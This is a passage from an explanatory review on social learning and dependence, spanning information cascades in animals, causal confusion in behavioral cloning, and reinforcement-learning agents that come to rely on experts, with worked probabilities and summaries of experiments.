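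The first animal has only its own signal, so it follows that. If the second animal's signal agrees with the first animal's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own signal. Either way, its choice reveals what it saw. There are three possible results:

- both animals are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
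- they choose differently, with probability 0.42

If the first two animals choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third animal is in the same position as the first. If they agree, a cascade starts, and the third animal copies them whatever its own signal is. When its signal points the other way, it has two signals against one, and the first two animals are still right with probability 0.7. The fourth animal learns nothing from the third one's choice, so it copies too, as does every animal after it.

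A cascade starts as soon as one choice leads by two. The chance that it is wrong is:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

An animal deciding alone is wrong 30% of the time. Cascades start after 3.4 animals on average, and only about 1% of groups of ten finish without one. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that an undecided individual flips a coin. About 25% of cascades are then wrong, because the second animal may have agreed with the first only by chance.

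Once a cascade has started, further animals add no information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describe this as a complete blockage of learning. An onlooker who saw twenty animals flee and treated them as twenty independent judgments would be almost certain there was a predator, but would still have a 16% chance of being wrong.

Groups do much better if their members judge independently. King and Cowlishaw (2007), in *When to use social information*, calculate the chance that the majority of a group is right, where n is the number of animals and q is the chance that each one is right:

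Σ C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k animals out of n. With q = 0.7, the majority of five independent animals is right 84% of the time, about as often as a cascade of any length. The majority of 21 is right 97% of the time.

A cascade is also easy to break, because it depends on a lead of only two. *Interacting Information Cascades* considers a player who sees two groups in cascades on opposite choices. The two cascades cancel out, so the player follows its own signal, which ends one of them. In long laboratory versions of the game, people leave cascades more often than the theory predicts, so real groups may lose less information than the calculation suggests.

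### What the first mover lacks

An animal that joins a cascade is right 84% of the time because the animals ahead of it have already sampled. If it has to move first, it is right only 70% of the time, so its error rate nearly doubles.

A larger group can be as accurate as a smaller one even if its members are individually less accurate. In King and Cowlishaw's model, the majority of a group of 21 is right 90% of the time if each animal alone is right 64% of the time. In a group of three, each animal must be right 80% of the time for the majority to do as well. King and Cowlishaw suggest this helps explain why animals in larger groups can spend less time watching for predators. If they had to decide alone, animals from the large group would be wrong 36% of the time and those from the small group 20%, unless they began to watch more carefully.

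Cascades also make it more likely that nobody reacts to a predator. When one is present, there is a 0.09 probability that the first two animals both miss it and stay. All the others then stay, including those that see the predator, however large the group is. If ten animals decided independently, the chance that all ten stayed would be about six in a million.

The follower in a cascade conforms but isn't dependent, because it would use its own signal if it were alone. Rogers's copier is more like the dependent car, because with nobody to copy, it has no information about the environment and is right only half the time.

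### From evolved followers to trained ones

In Rogers's model, as copiers spread, fewer animals sample the environment and the copied information gets worse. Individual learning then becomes worthwhile again, which limits how far copying spreads. Behavioral cloning from fixed recordings has no such limit. In the worked example from the previous section, the neighboring drivers in the recordings react correctly 98% of the time, no matter how many cars use the network that learned to follow them.

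In Rogers's example, the equivalent would be for every generation to copy an outside group of individual learners. Copiers would then have a fitness of 1.20 however common they were, and would replace every individual learner in the population. The harm would appear only when the outside group left, because copiers would then have only each other to follow and their fitness would fall to 1.00.

Engineers could restore the limit by continuing to collect data. If many cars used the dependent policy, new recordings would show neighbors driving through red lights. Once the neighbors' accuracy fell below the 69% threshold in the worked example, a policy trained on the new recordings could learn to stop without relying on neighbors, but by then many cars would already have run red lights.

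Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulate a trained follower that keeps updating. A population of 1,000 people can learn about a changing world for themselves, copy each other, or copy an AI system that matches the population's average knowledge at every step. With individual learning alone, the long-run level of knowledge is 0.58 on their scale, and adding the AI system does not change it. The system is only as accurate as the people it learns from, so it gets worse when fewer of them learn for themselves.

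The theory of reliability applies to a cloned car that follows its neighbors, but the costly information hypothesis doesn't explain this behavior. The camera records the light in every frame, so the policy can use it without extra effort. In Rogers's model, copying can't spread if individual learning doesn't reduce fitness, because individual learners are always right. But the car's software is wrong about 10% of lights, and the neighbors are right more often. An animal with the same two sources would also do best to follow its neighbors when they disagreed with its own evidence.

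In the cascade model, an animal with nobody ahead of it uses its own signal, whereas the cloned car drives on when its neighbors are gone. Natural selection also acts on what animals do when they are alone, because an animal that strays from its group and ignores a predator is likely to leave fewer offspring. Cloning from recordings without empty roads has no comparable penalty for mistakes the car makes when alone.

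Reinforcement learning can be closer to the biological models. In the experiments of Ndousse and colleagues, the penalty for mistakes resembles the cost c, because a learner can avoid it by following a skilled agent. If all the agents are learning at once, copiers can also run short of agents worth copying, as in Rogers's model. But if the skilled agents are present throughout training and never change, the learner can follow them without loss until someone removes them.

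## Experiments on single agents that learn the wrong cue

A cloned policy can learn the wrong cue even when no other agents are around. In most experiments on causal confusion, the misleading cue comes from the agent's own past, such as its last action or current speed. Researchers can add such a cue to the observations or remove it without changing anything else, which is much harder to do with the traffic around a car.

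### The dashboard brake light

De Haan and colleagues illustrate the brake-light problem with two hypothetical driving networks trained by behavioral cloning. Both receive a view of the road through the windshield, and one also receives a view of the dashboard, including its brake light. The network with the dashboard view learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the other learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well despite having less information.

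To test the idea, they used five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and cloned it under two conditions:

- In the "confounded" condition, the observations included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a digit drawn on the screen.
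- In the "original" condition, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no digit.

The networks in both conditions had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the original clones' rewards approached the expert's. The confounded clones needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. This difference did not show up in prediction error on held-out recordings, which was close to zero in both conditions. In Pong, the confounded clone had the lower prediction error but earned less reward when it played.

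De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks of the same design learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
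| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the recorded driving better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts alone would be weak evidence because they varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55, but the network with the history also did worse on distance and interventions. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic imitation learning. Wang and colleagues had not attributed the result to causal confusion, and these figures don't show which part of the history the network relied on.

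A closer statistical analysis of the recordings may not expose the false cue. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carries about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The previous action, which is the false cue, carried 0.654 bits, so it ranked above one of the true causes.

Standard methods for finding causes in recorded data use a stricter test, which measures how much information an input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three inputs scored below 0.03 bits, and the false cue scored highest. The test fails because the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state, so the current state adds no information even though the expert is responding to it. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to intervene, by trying out policies or questioning the expert.

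### The copycat problem

In these five tasks, the researchers themselves added the previous action to the observations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same failure occurs without this step. A policy that sees its last few observations can often work out which action came between them. It can then predict the expert well by repeating that action. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

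Their example is a car waiting at a red light that turns green. If a recording shows 30 seconds of waiting and 30 seconds of driving at ten frames per second, a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in only one of the 600 frames, the one in which the driver sets off. When that policy controls the car, it keeps repeating the action of waiting and never sets off.

Spencer and colleagues note that the learner's errors in such cases are unevenly distributed. In the example, the policy has an overall error rate of only one in 600 but is always wrong when the action has to change.

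Wen and colleagues tested whether clones of an expert copied their own past actions when controlling six simulated robots. They withheld the robots' velocities, so a clone needed its current and previous observations to tell how the robot was moving. They then trained a separate small network to predict each agent's next action from its last nine actions alone. If a clone was copying itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's.

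The clone was easier to predict than the expert on all six robots. Prediction error was about 3 times as large for the expert as for the clone on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 39 times as large on Humanoid. The HalfCheetah clone earned 61% of the expert's reward, and the Humanoid clone earned 11%. Across the six robots, clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. However, six robots of very different difficulty are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

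On Hopper, Wen and colleagues also trained a clone to discard information about its previous action, except for what that action shared with the next one. This clone's error in predicting the expert was more than ten times the ordinary clone's (0.0095 against 0.0009), but it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). The expert earned 1,780, so removing the shortcut solved only part of the problem.

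The previous observation helped the clones as well as harming them. Ordinary clones that saw both the previous and current observations earned more reward than clones that saw only the current one on five of the six robots. On HalfCheetah, the average reward rose from −38 to 820. The previous observation made copying possible, but it also showed how the robot was moving, so deleting it would have removed both the shortcut and information the policy needed.

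### The inertia problem

A car's speed can mislead a driving policy in the same way as the policy's previous action. Codevilla and colleagues gave their policies the car's speed because a single image doesn't show whether the car must accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. In the recordings, however, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The policy learns that low speed goes with no throttle, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

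Codevilla and colleagues counted the drives that failed because the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. They compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the 10-hour policies did best. All the data came from one simulated town and one automated expert. They suggest that extra hours of such data mostly repeat common behavior and add too few of the rare situations that would correct the policy.

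To reduce the problem, the researchers trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive, so that it would use visible features such as free space and traffic lights and rely less on the car's measured speed. In a new town with new weather, this raised the share of completed trips from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

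Training on the same recordings with the same method can also produce different faults. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often and tended to stop where there was no danger.

A car with the inertia problem stays stopped when it should go, and the cloned car on the empty road keeps driving when it should stop. Both policies follow a cue that was nearly always right in the recordings.

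### Policy confounding

Reinforcement learning agents can create a misleading correlation through their own habits, even without recordings of an expert. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles on one way of doing a task, it keeps meeting the same situations. Features of those situations then become reliable cues, but only while the agent keeps its habit.

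The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal is correct. It earns 1 point for reaching the correct goal and loses 1 for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 for each step. It can remember the signal, and it always sees its own location.

A trained agent takes an upper route after one signal and a lower route after the other. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose the correct goal. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, agents slipped from one route to the other and could no longer choose the correct goal.

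We can express the difference with the symbol do from the causal model of the traffic example. Under its usual policy, the agent is at the green goal only if the signal was green, so the reward is 1. If we place the agent at the green goal, its location no longer depends on the signal, so the reward may be 1 or −1.

Suau and colleagues found the same failure in two other small environments. In one, the agent had to collect a key at the start of a corridor and then open a door at the end. It learned to use its location as a sign that it had the key, and failed when the researchers started it near the door without the key. In the other, the agent learned a route along the top row of a grid and failed when an obstacle forced it into the bottom row. The observation included the row number at every step, but the trained policy had stopped using the number because it never changed on the usual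 route.

In all three environments, agents trained with PPO, a common training method, at first improved in both the normal and the changed versions. Their scores in the changed version fell only after they had committed to a particular route, while their scores in the normal version stayed high.

PPO learns only from the current policy's runs. DQN also reuses stored experience from older policies, and agents trained with it kept the ability. In the maze, they lost it when the store held only the last 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, because nearly all of the 10,000 came from similar policies.

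Suau and colleagues used simple environments to explain the effect and left open how often it occurs in realistic tasks. If it does occur there, a learner that settles into always following a skilled neighbor might lose an ability it had earlier in training, because it would rarely have to find the way or detect the hazard itself.

### How a neighbor differs from a brake light

The dashboard light shows only whether the driver is braking. In the recordings, this is evidence about the road because the expert braked for a reason. Once the policy is driving, the light reflects only the policy's own choice. A neighbor's braking, however, is still evidence about the hazard, as long as the neighbor is present and can detect it.

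Copying its own previous actions is a fault that tends to show up in an ordinary test drive, because those actions no longer indicate what the expert would do once the policy replaces the expert. The car may then fail to set off on any kind of road. A car that depends on its neighbors can pass the same test on a busy street because the neighbors keep supplying the right cue. In this way it is more like the agent in the maze, whose habit worked until the ice pushed it off its route.

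Engineers can cover the dashboard light without removing information the policy needs, but hiding the neighboring cars would remove some. The previous observation in Wen and colleagues' experiments is a closer parallel to the neighboring cars, because it too contained both a shortcut and necessary information.

Low prediction error on recordings doesn't reveal which cue a policy uses. In Pong, in Wang and colleagues' driving experiment, and in the Hopper comparison, the agent that predicted the expert better performed worse. The same problem arises in the worked traffic example, where an engineer who selected the policy with the lower prediction error would choose the one that follows its neighbors and never stops on an empty road. None of the experiments measures how often policies come to depend on other agents.

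### Whether larger models and more data help

According to one argument, no number of additional recordings can remove causal confusion. If an unobserved factor affects how a cue relates to the right action, the network learns an average of that relationship over the mix of conditions in its data.

In the traffic example, suppose 10% of the training scenes show empty roads and the network can't distinguish an empty road from one with moving cars. When the software reports red and nobody brakes, the light is red 4% of the time in traffic and 69% of the time on empty roads. The network learns the weighted average, 21%, which is wrong for both, and training it on a hundred times as many recordings would give the same result.

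A common reply is that large networks can infer many such factors without labels. For example, a camera image shows whether other cars are present. The reply also appeals to compression, because fewer simple rules can predict all of the data as it becomes more varied. Once the data include empty roads, a rule such as "stop when others stop" needs more exceptions than a rule based on the traffic light. Larger networks trained on more varied data should therefore rely less on the shortcut. This reply assumes that the data include situations where the shortcut fails, and that the true cause is visible enough to predict the action better than the shortcut does.

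Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested the effect of scale, first on a toy version of the brake-light problem. A network sees whether an obstacle is present, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. The expert brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Because obstacles last for several steps, the brake light is also a good predictor. They scored each network as follows:

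c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A score of 0 means the obstacle alone and the light alone make braking equally likely. The score is higher if the network responds more to the obstacle, and is infinite if the network never brakes for the light alone.

A linear network made no progress toward the correct solution, which uses the right cue, even though it had the same information as the other networks and a linear rule can solve the task perfectly. All the networks with nonlinear layers came close to that solution, and deeper ones did so faster.

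The toy problem is favorable to scale because the obstacle predicts the expert's action perfectly and the light does not. Whenever an obstacle appears or disappears, the data contain a step in which the light gives the wrong answer. The traffic example differs because the software misreads 10% of lights. If we replace the obstacle with the software's report and the brake light with the neighbors' braking, a perfectly calibrated clone of the expert has this score, using natural logarithms:

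c = log 0.044 − log 0.576 ≈ −2.6

The negative score means that the clone responds more to the neighbors than to the software's report. A deeper network or more recordings of the same traffic can help a learner find the best predictor of the expert, but in this example that predictor is the neighbors' behavior, so either change would only bring the learner closer to −2.6. If the software never made mistakes, the best score would be infinite, as in the toy problem.

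Guo and colleagues studied a small correcting network for which the shortcut is also the best solution to the training problem. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the robot's main policy succeeded in 57.5% of trials on its own. Adding the correcting network raised this to 95.0%, but when the network also received the main policy's action as an input, success fell to 40.0%, below the rate without correction. In many of the failed trials, the gripper hovered over the target, making small adjustments until time ran out.

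Yue and colleagues then looked for the effect of scale in networks that play video games. They collected more than 8,300 hours of human play from over 40 games and used about 7,000 hours to compare networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The networks take the screen and the player's previous actions as input, so they can copy those actions instead of responding to the game. Yue and colleagues kept the previous actions because the resulting play looked more human.

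To measure how much a network relied on the screen, they randomly replaced about half the frames in a sequence with frames from other scenes of the same game and left the actions unchanged. The score adds up how far the network's predictions moved:

score = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) )

Here o is the original sequence of frames, õ is the altered one, a is the sequence of actions, and f gives the network's probabilities for the next action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A network that only copied previous actions would score zero.

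The score generally rose with network size and the amount of data, except that larger networks did not reliably score higher on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. Yue and colleagues conclude that engineers may be able to reduce causal confusion simply by using larger networks and larger, more varied datasets.

This seems to conflict with the results of Codevilla and colleagues, whose cars got stuck more often as the training data grew. But the smallest dataset in the game study, 30 million frames or about 420 hours of play, was roughly four times the size of the largest driving dataset. The game recordings were also far more varied than drives through a single town. The driving study counted failures on the road, while the game study measured how much a network's predictions changed.

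A higher score doesn't always mean a better policy. The scores kept rising during training even after the networks had begun to overfit, with their predictions on new recordings getting worse. To compare networks fairly, Yue and colleagues used the version of each with the lowest error on new recordings.

The score measures how much a network relies on the screen as a whole, not which part it uses. In a driving version of the test, replacing a frame would change both the traffic light and the neighboring cars. A policy that responded only to the cars could score as high as one that responded only to the light. To distinguish them, researchers would have to change the cars but not the light.

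## Experiments on agents trained alongside experts

In experiments by Ndousse and colleagues, one learner could at first do its task alone, but after long training beside skilled agents it mostly couldn't. The misleading cue in such experiments is another agent's behavior, as it is for the cloned car, and the researchers can remove that agent. Unlike the car, the learners are trained by reinforcement.

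### A task in which guessing is expensive

Ndousse and colleagues used a task called Goal Cycle, set on a 13-by-13 grid with obstacles and, in the main version, three goal squares in random positions. The agent has to keep visiting the goals in a fixed circular order, but the goals look identical and nothing on the grid shows the order. The agent always earns 1 point for the first goal it enters. After that, it earns 1 point for entering the next goal in the order and loses 1.5 points for entering any other goal.

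Three goals allow only two circular orders, so a single guess is enough to find the right one. The guess is right half the time, and on average it changes the score by:

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25

An agent that learns from the result can then earn a point at every goal, which soon makes up for any loss from the guess. An agent that hasn't yet learned to do this and keeps guessing loses a quarter of a point per goal, so it would do better to stop after the first goal. All the agents that trained alone ended up doing so, earning at most 1 point per episode.

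Other novices trained on a grid with two experts. The researchers had trained the experts with a small penalty that they raised gradually. The experts gained nothing by helping, and a novice could see them only within its 7-by-7-square view. Each agent turned from red to blue as it collected points and went back to red after a mistake, so a novice could see which agents were doing well.

The experts' presence was not enough by itself. Novices trained with a standard reinforcement learning method also stopped after one goal, even with experts around them. Ndousse and colleagues explain this with the formula that such methods use to adjust the network:

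∇J(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ

Here sₜ is what the agent observes at step t, aₜ is its action, and Rₜ is the reward it collects afterward. If a novice watches an expert but gets no reward itself, every Rₜ is zero and the network doesn't change.

They therefore trained the network to predict the novice's next observation as well, with this added penalty for errors:

(1/T) Σₜ | sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁ |

In this formula, ŝₜ₊₁ is the predicted observation and T is the number of steps. The novice sees the experts, so the network can predict well only if it anticipates their movements. The penalty doesn't require the novice to copy them. With this addition, the novice scored higher than the experts in most of the five training runs, because it let an expert find the order and lose points for mistakes before following it. In some of the other runs, the novice learned nothing useful.

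These novices did not follow every agent indiscriminately. In a maze with two randomly moving agents as well as the experts, they still did better than agents trained alone or by imitation.

### Better in company, worse alone

Ndousse and colleagues followed one successful novice through its training and tested it with and without the experts. At first it also did well alone, because it could find the order by trial and error. After about 500,000 episodes, its score kept rising when the experts were present but fell when it was alone. Without the experts, it mostly avoided exploring, which the researchers describe as a safe but conservative strategy.

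The decline resembles how Suau and colleagues' agents, which also learned with the training method PPO, lost abilities. A novice that always waits for an expert may get too little practice alone, although Ndousse and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In a second version of the run, after about 500,000 episodes, the novice trained alone in 75% of episodes and with experts in the other 25%. This novice kept its ability to work alone, and with experts it did about as well as the novice that always trained with them. When alone, it also scored higher than agents that had only trained alone, though those agents never learned to go beyond the first goal.

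The switch came at about the time the solo score would otherwise have started to fall. The result therefore suggests that mixed training can preserve an ability, but doesn't show that it can restore one already lost. Both curves also come from a single random seed, so we don't know how often the decline occurs or whether 75% is a good proportion.

The novice held back when it had nobody to follow, whereas the cloned car drives on. In Goal Cycle, an agent that holds back only misses out on points it could have earned. The equivalent in driving would be a car that stops whenever the road is empty, which would be a nuisance but much less dangerous than running red lights. How a dependent policy behaves when alone therefore depends on the default it learned in training. Goal Cycle penalizes wrong moves, so the novice learned to be cautious by default.

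### When learners come to rely on others

When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong guesses, novices trained beside experts didn't come to rely on them. A guess now gained half a point on average instead of losing a quarter. In a new version of the task with four goals, these novices performed about as well as the original experts, which suggests that they had learned to explore for themselves. This agrees with the costly information hypothesis from biology, which predicts that animals copy more when learning for themselves is riskier or takes more effort.

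An earlier post from the same project, *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), describes a simpler task in which agents searched a cluttered grid for a goal they could recognize. Over five training runs, novices trained with experts learned no better than novices trained without them. In another experiment, the experts could see the goals of Goal Cycle but the novice couldn't. The novice learned to follow the experts reliably but never reached their level. If it had failed when alone, that would not have counted as dependence, because it had no direct evidence to use.

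In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) varied what the learner could see more systematically. The learner had to reach a goal hidden in one of the corners of a set of rooms. A teacher that always knew the right corner walked straight there. The learner earned a reward only for reaching the goal, not for following the teacher.

When the learner could see the whole map and the goal, the teacher did not affect how fast it learned or how well it performed in the end. When the goal was invisible, the learner with a teacher at first did no better than one without, but later it improved greatly. Once the map had grown to four rooms, a learner without a teacher that couldn't see the goal sometimes failed to finish, while one with a teacher went to the goal almost immediately.

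Borsa and colleagues then gave the learner a view of only its immediate surroundings, about the size of one room. The teacher was now useful even when the goal was visible at close range, because its path showed where to look. The learner learned to find the teacher, move as close as possible and follow it to the goal. Without further training, it could do the same in a map of nine rooms, where it reached goals in places it had never visited.

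The researchers then removed the teacher and described the learner as "quite lost." It went to a goal if one was in view. Otherwise it stayed in its starting room and waited for the teacher to appear, although it had followed the teacher across the same map many times. The researchers give no scores for this test, so it is unknown how much the learner's performance dropped.

This learner recognized the goal and responded correctly when it saw one, but it had never learned to search. The cloned car, by contrast, doesn't respond to a red light that is in view. The learner still counts as dependent, as the car does, because a learner that explored the rooms could have found the goal by itself.

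Borsa and colleagues tried to break the learner's dependence on the teacher by hiding the teacher part of the time. They first hid it with a probability of 25%, then raised the probability in steps of 25 percentage points until the teacher was always hidden. The learner could then handle the map alone.

Part of this pattern follows from a short argument in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by a team at DeepMind. Suppose an agent can see everything that affects its reward, the expert's behavior doesn't change that reward, and the agent learns a separate value for every situation. Watching the expert then adds nothing to the agent's estimate of how good each action is, so reinforcement learning gives it no reason to watch. The agent can come to rely on the expert only if one of these conditions fails, for example because something important is hidden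 or because the agent has to treat similar situations alike, as every neural network does.

The argument would apply to a car whose software read every traffic light correctly, but the software in the worked example misreads one in ten. The experts in Goal Cycle have no special access to hidden information, but after trying the goals, they know the order, which a newcomer doesn't.

### What remains after the expert leaves

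A learner may follow an expert without remembering anything, or it may watch once and then manage by itself. To tell these apart, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, tested agents under three conditions: with the expert present for the whole episode, for the first half only, and not at all. They combined the three scores into one measure:

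CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

CT stands for cultural transmission, E is the expert's score, and the three A's are the agent's scores under the three conditions. The invented agents below show what the measure can and can't distinguish. Their scores are fractions of the expert's.

| Agent | Expert always there | Expert there for half | Alone | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
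| Follows but remembers nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Manages equally well alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Never learned the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can't reach a CT of 1 unless it scores nothing alone or does better than the expert. A high CT therefore means the agent gains a lot from the expert, which is what Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted to measure, but it also tends to mean the agent does poorly alone. A CT near zero could come from an agent that does well alone or from one that does badly even with the expert, so we need the solo score to detect dependence.

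The task was a three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle, with hills and obstacles. The agent had to visit colored spheres in a hidden order, which it could follow in either direction. It gained a point for each correct sphere and lost one for each mistake. With five spheres, an agent that picks an order at random has a one in twelve chance of being right.

Bhoopchand and colleagues used a training method they call expert dropout, in which the expert, a scripted character, switched between visible and hidden with a fixed probability at every time step of an episode. An agent that only followed would stop earning points whenever the expert vanished, so remembering the route was useful. In the mixed training of Ndousse and colleagues, by contrast, the experts were either present for the whole episode or absent throughout.

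The researchers then removed one component of training at a time, with ten random seeds for each version. Agents scored nothing if they lacked an expert to watch, memory in their network, or extra training in predicting the expert's position. Agents that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres altogether, as the lone learners in Goal Cycle had learned to stop after the first goal. When the expert was always visible during training, agents learned faster but reached a lower CT than with dropout.

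Another test measured how long the memory lasted. An expert accompanied the agent for 900 time steps and then left for good, and the agent continued alone for up to nine more periods of 900 steps. The agent trained with dropout still scored well for several of these periods, although its training episodes had lasted only two. The agent trained without dropout failed once the expert left. Only the agent trained with dropout had also trained on a growing range of worlds, so the ten-seed comparison is better evidence for the effect of dropout alone.

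The agent remembered what it had seen. Each task had two equally good solutions, the correct order and its reverse, and the expert demonstrated only one. Across 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction it had been shown.

However, the agent couldn't solve the task if the expert was absent from the start. Dropout had only taught it to continue alone after the expert left. A car with the same fault would remember that a junction has a red light because it had seen other cars stop there a minute earlier, but would run a red light at a junction where it arrived first.

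Part of this failure came from how the researchers trained the agent. In an easy world with four spheres, a typical agent learned first to move around, then to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order by its own experiments. In this last stage its CT fell back toward zero because it no longer needed the expert. For their best agent, the researchers made the worlds harder whenever its CT rose above a threshold. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that in one such experiment the steady supply of new tasks kept the agent from reaching the last stage. An agent that looks dependent at one point in training may therefore become independent later if the task stays the same, the opposite of what happened to the novice in the study by Ndousse and colleagues.

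Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a unit in the agent's memory whose activity clearly indicated whether the expert was present. The agent therefore had the equivalent of the traffic example's separate "nobody present" input, but it still failed alone because it had never learned to find the order without help.

### A task in which company made no difference

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, found no benefit from experts. Their agents played a game similar to Minecraft, in which a player can earn 22 achievements, such as collecting stone or making a furnace, while staying fed and avoiding monsters. The researchers trained new agents beside experts and used the CT measure to compare the new agents with others that couldn't see the experts.

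| Training condition | Average achievements |
|---|---|
| Could not see the experts | 15.44 |
| Saw the experts throughout | 14.44 |
| Saw the experts throughout, with prediction training | 15.44 |
| Saw the experts for the first 50 steps | 14.68 |
| Saw the experts for the first 50 steps, with prediction training | 15.12 |
| The experts themselves | 15.84 |

These figures give a CT of −0.056 without the prediction training and −0.010 with it, each with an uncertainty of about 0.08. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods don't learn from others in this game.

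However, the measure could hardly have shown a benefit, because an agent that couldn't see the experts already reached 97% of their score. If watching them had raised an agent to the experts' level in both conditions, its CT would have been (15.84 − 15.44) / 15.84, or about 0.025, well within the uncertainty. The result still fits the earlier findings, since learners that do well alone gain little by relying on others.

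The 15.44 figure comes from agents that trained without seeing the experts. The study also did not test agents alone after they had trained beside experts, so these figures would not show whether an agent had become dependent on them.

In the condition without visible experts, the experts were still in the world, but the researchers had made them invisible so that every agent could benefit equally from the tools they left behind. Agents in this game help each other by changing the world. In a separate experiment without experts, agents that needed a crafting table used one that another agent had built more than 90% of the time. Hiding the other agents removes only the cue, whereas removing them completely might make a policy do worse because it had lost their tables, even if it had never responded to their behavior.

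### Following a partner that is wrong

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the agent that had learned to remember an expert's route with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and repeatedly lost points. Its final score was far below the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by moving randomly or standing still.

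The agent's inputs included its recent rewards, which gave it direct evidence that something was wrong. A sensible agent would have followed the partner to the first wrong sphere, noticed the penalty and then looked for the right order. Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. The agent still navigated around obstacles skillfully. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they count as an ordinary loss of ability.

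An agent that follows a partner into a mistake may either depend on that partner or be conforming to it. This agent was dependent, because it also failed when it was alone from the start and so had no solution of its own for the partner to override.

The agent had learned from penalties, but it ignored them after training, when its network no longer changed and a penalty could affect its behavior only as an input, like the position of a sphere. To respond to that input, the network would have had to learn during training that a penalty means the partner is wrong. It had little chance to learn this because its partners were almost perfect, so following one had hardly ever led to a penalty.

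Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the same fault in their tests. When the expert showed a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating that route. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the agent also kept following an expert that started correctly and switched to a wrong order halfway through. It coped much better with a partner whose movements were partly random, and could still work out and remember the route until the noise exceeded 30%, though it had never met a noisy partner in training. The correct order of the spheres is still recognizable despite random errors, but a partner that consistently follows a wrong order gives no hint of it.

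If perfect partners lead to blind following, less reliable ones might prevent it. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, trained agents beside experts whose accuracy they could adjust. In one task, the agent had to guess the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining a point for each right digit and losing one for each wrong digit. It had several attempts at the same sequence, and the chance of seeing the expert fell steadily from one attempt to the next:

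p = 1 − k / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of attempts and k is the index of each attempt, starting from zero. With five attempts, the agent could see the expert all the time in the first, half the time in the third, and never in the last.

Cook and colleagues tested the trained agents on new sequences over several generations, where each generation could watch the best agent from the one before. Agents that had trained with the most accurate experts did worse than agents whose experts made some mistakes. Agents trained with very inaccurate experts also did poorly, because they didn't learn to use others at all. Cook and colleagues think the agents with the most accurate experts relied on them too much and so got too little practice learning for themselves. They didn't measure reliance separately in this comparison, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

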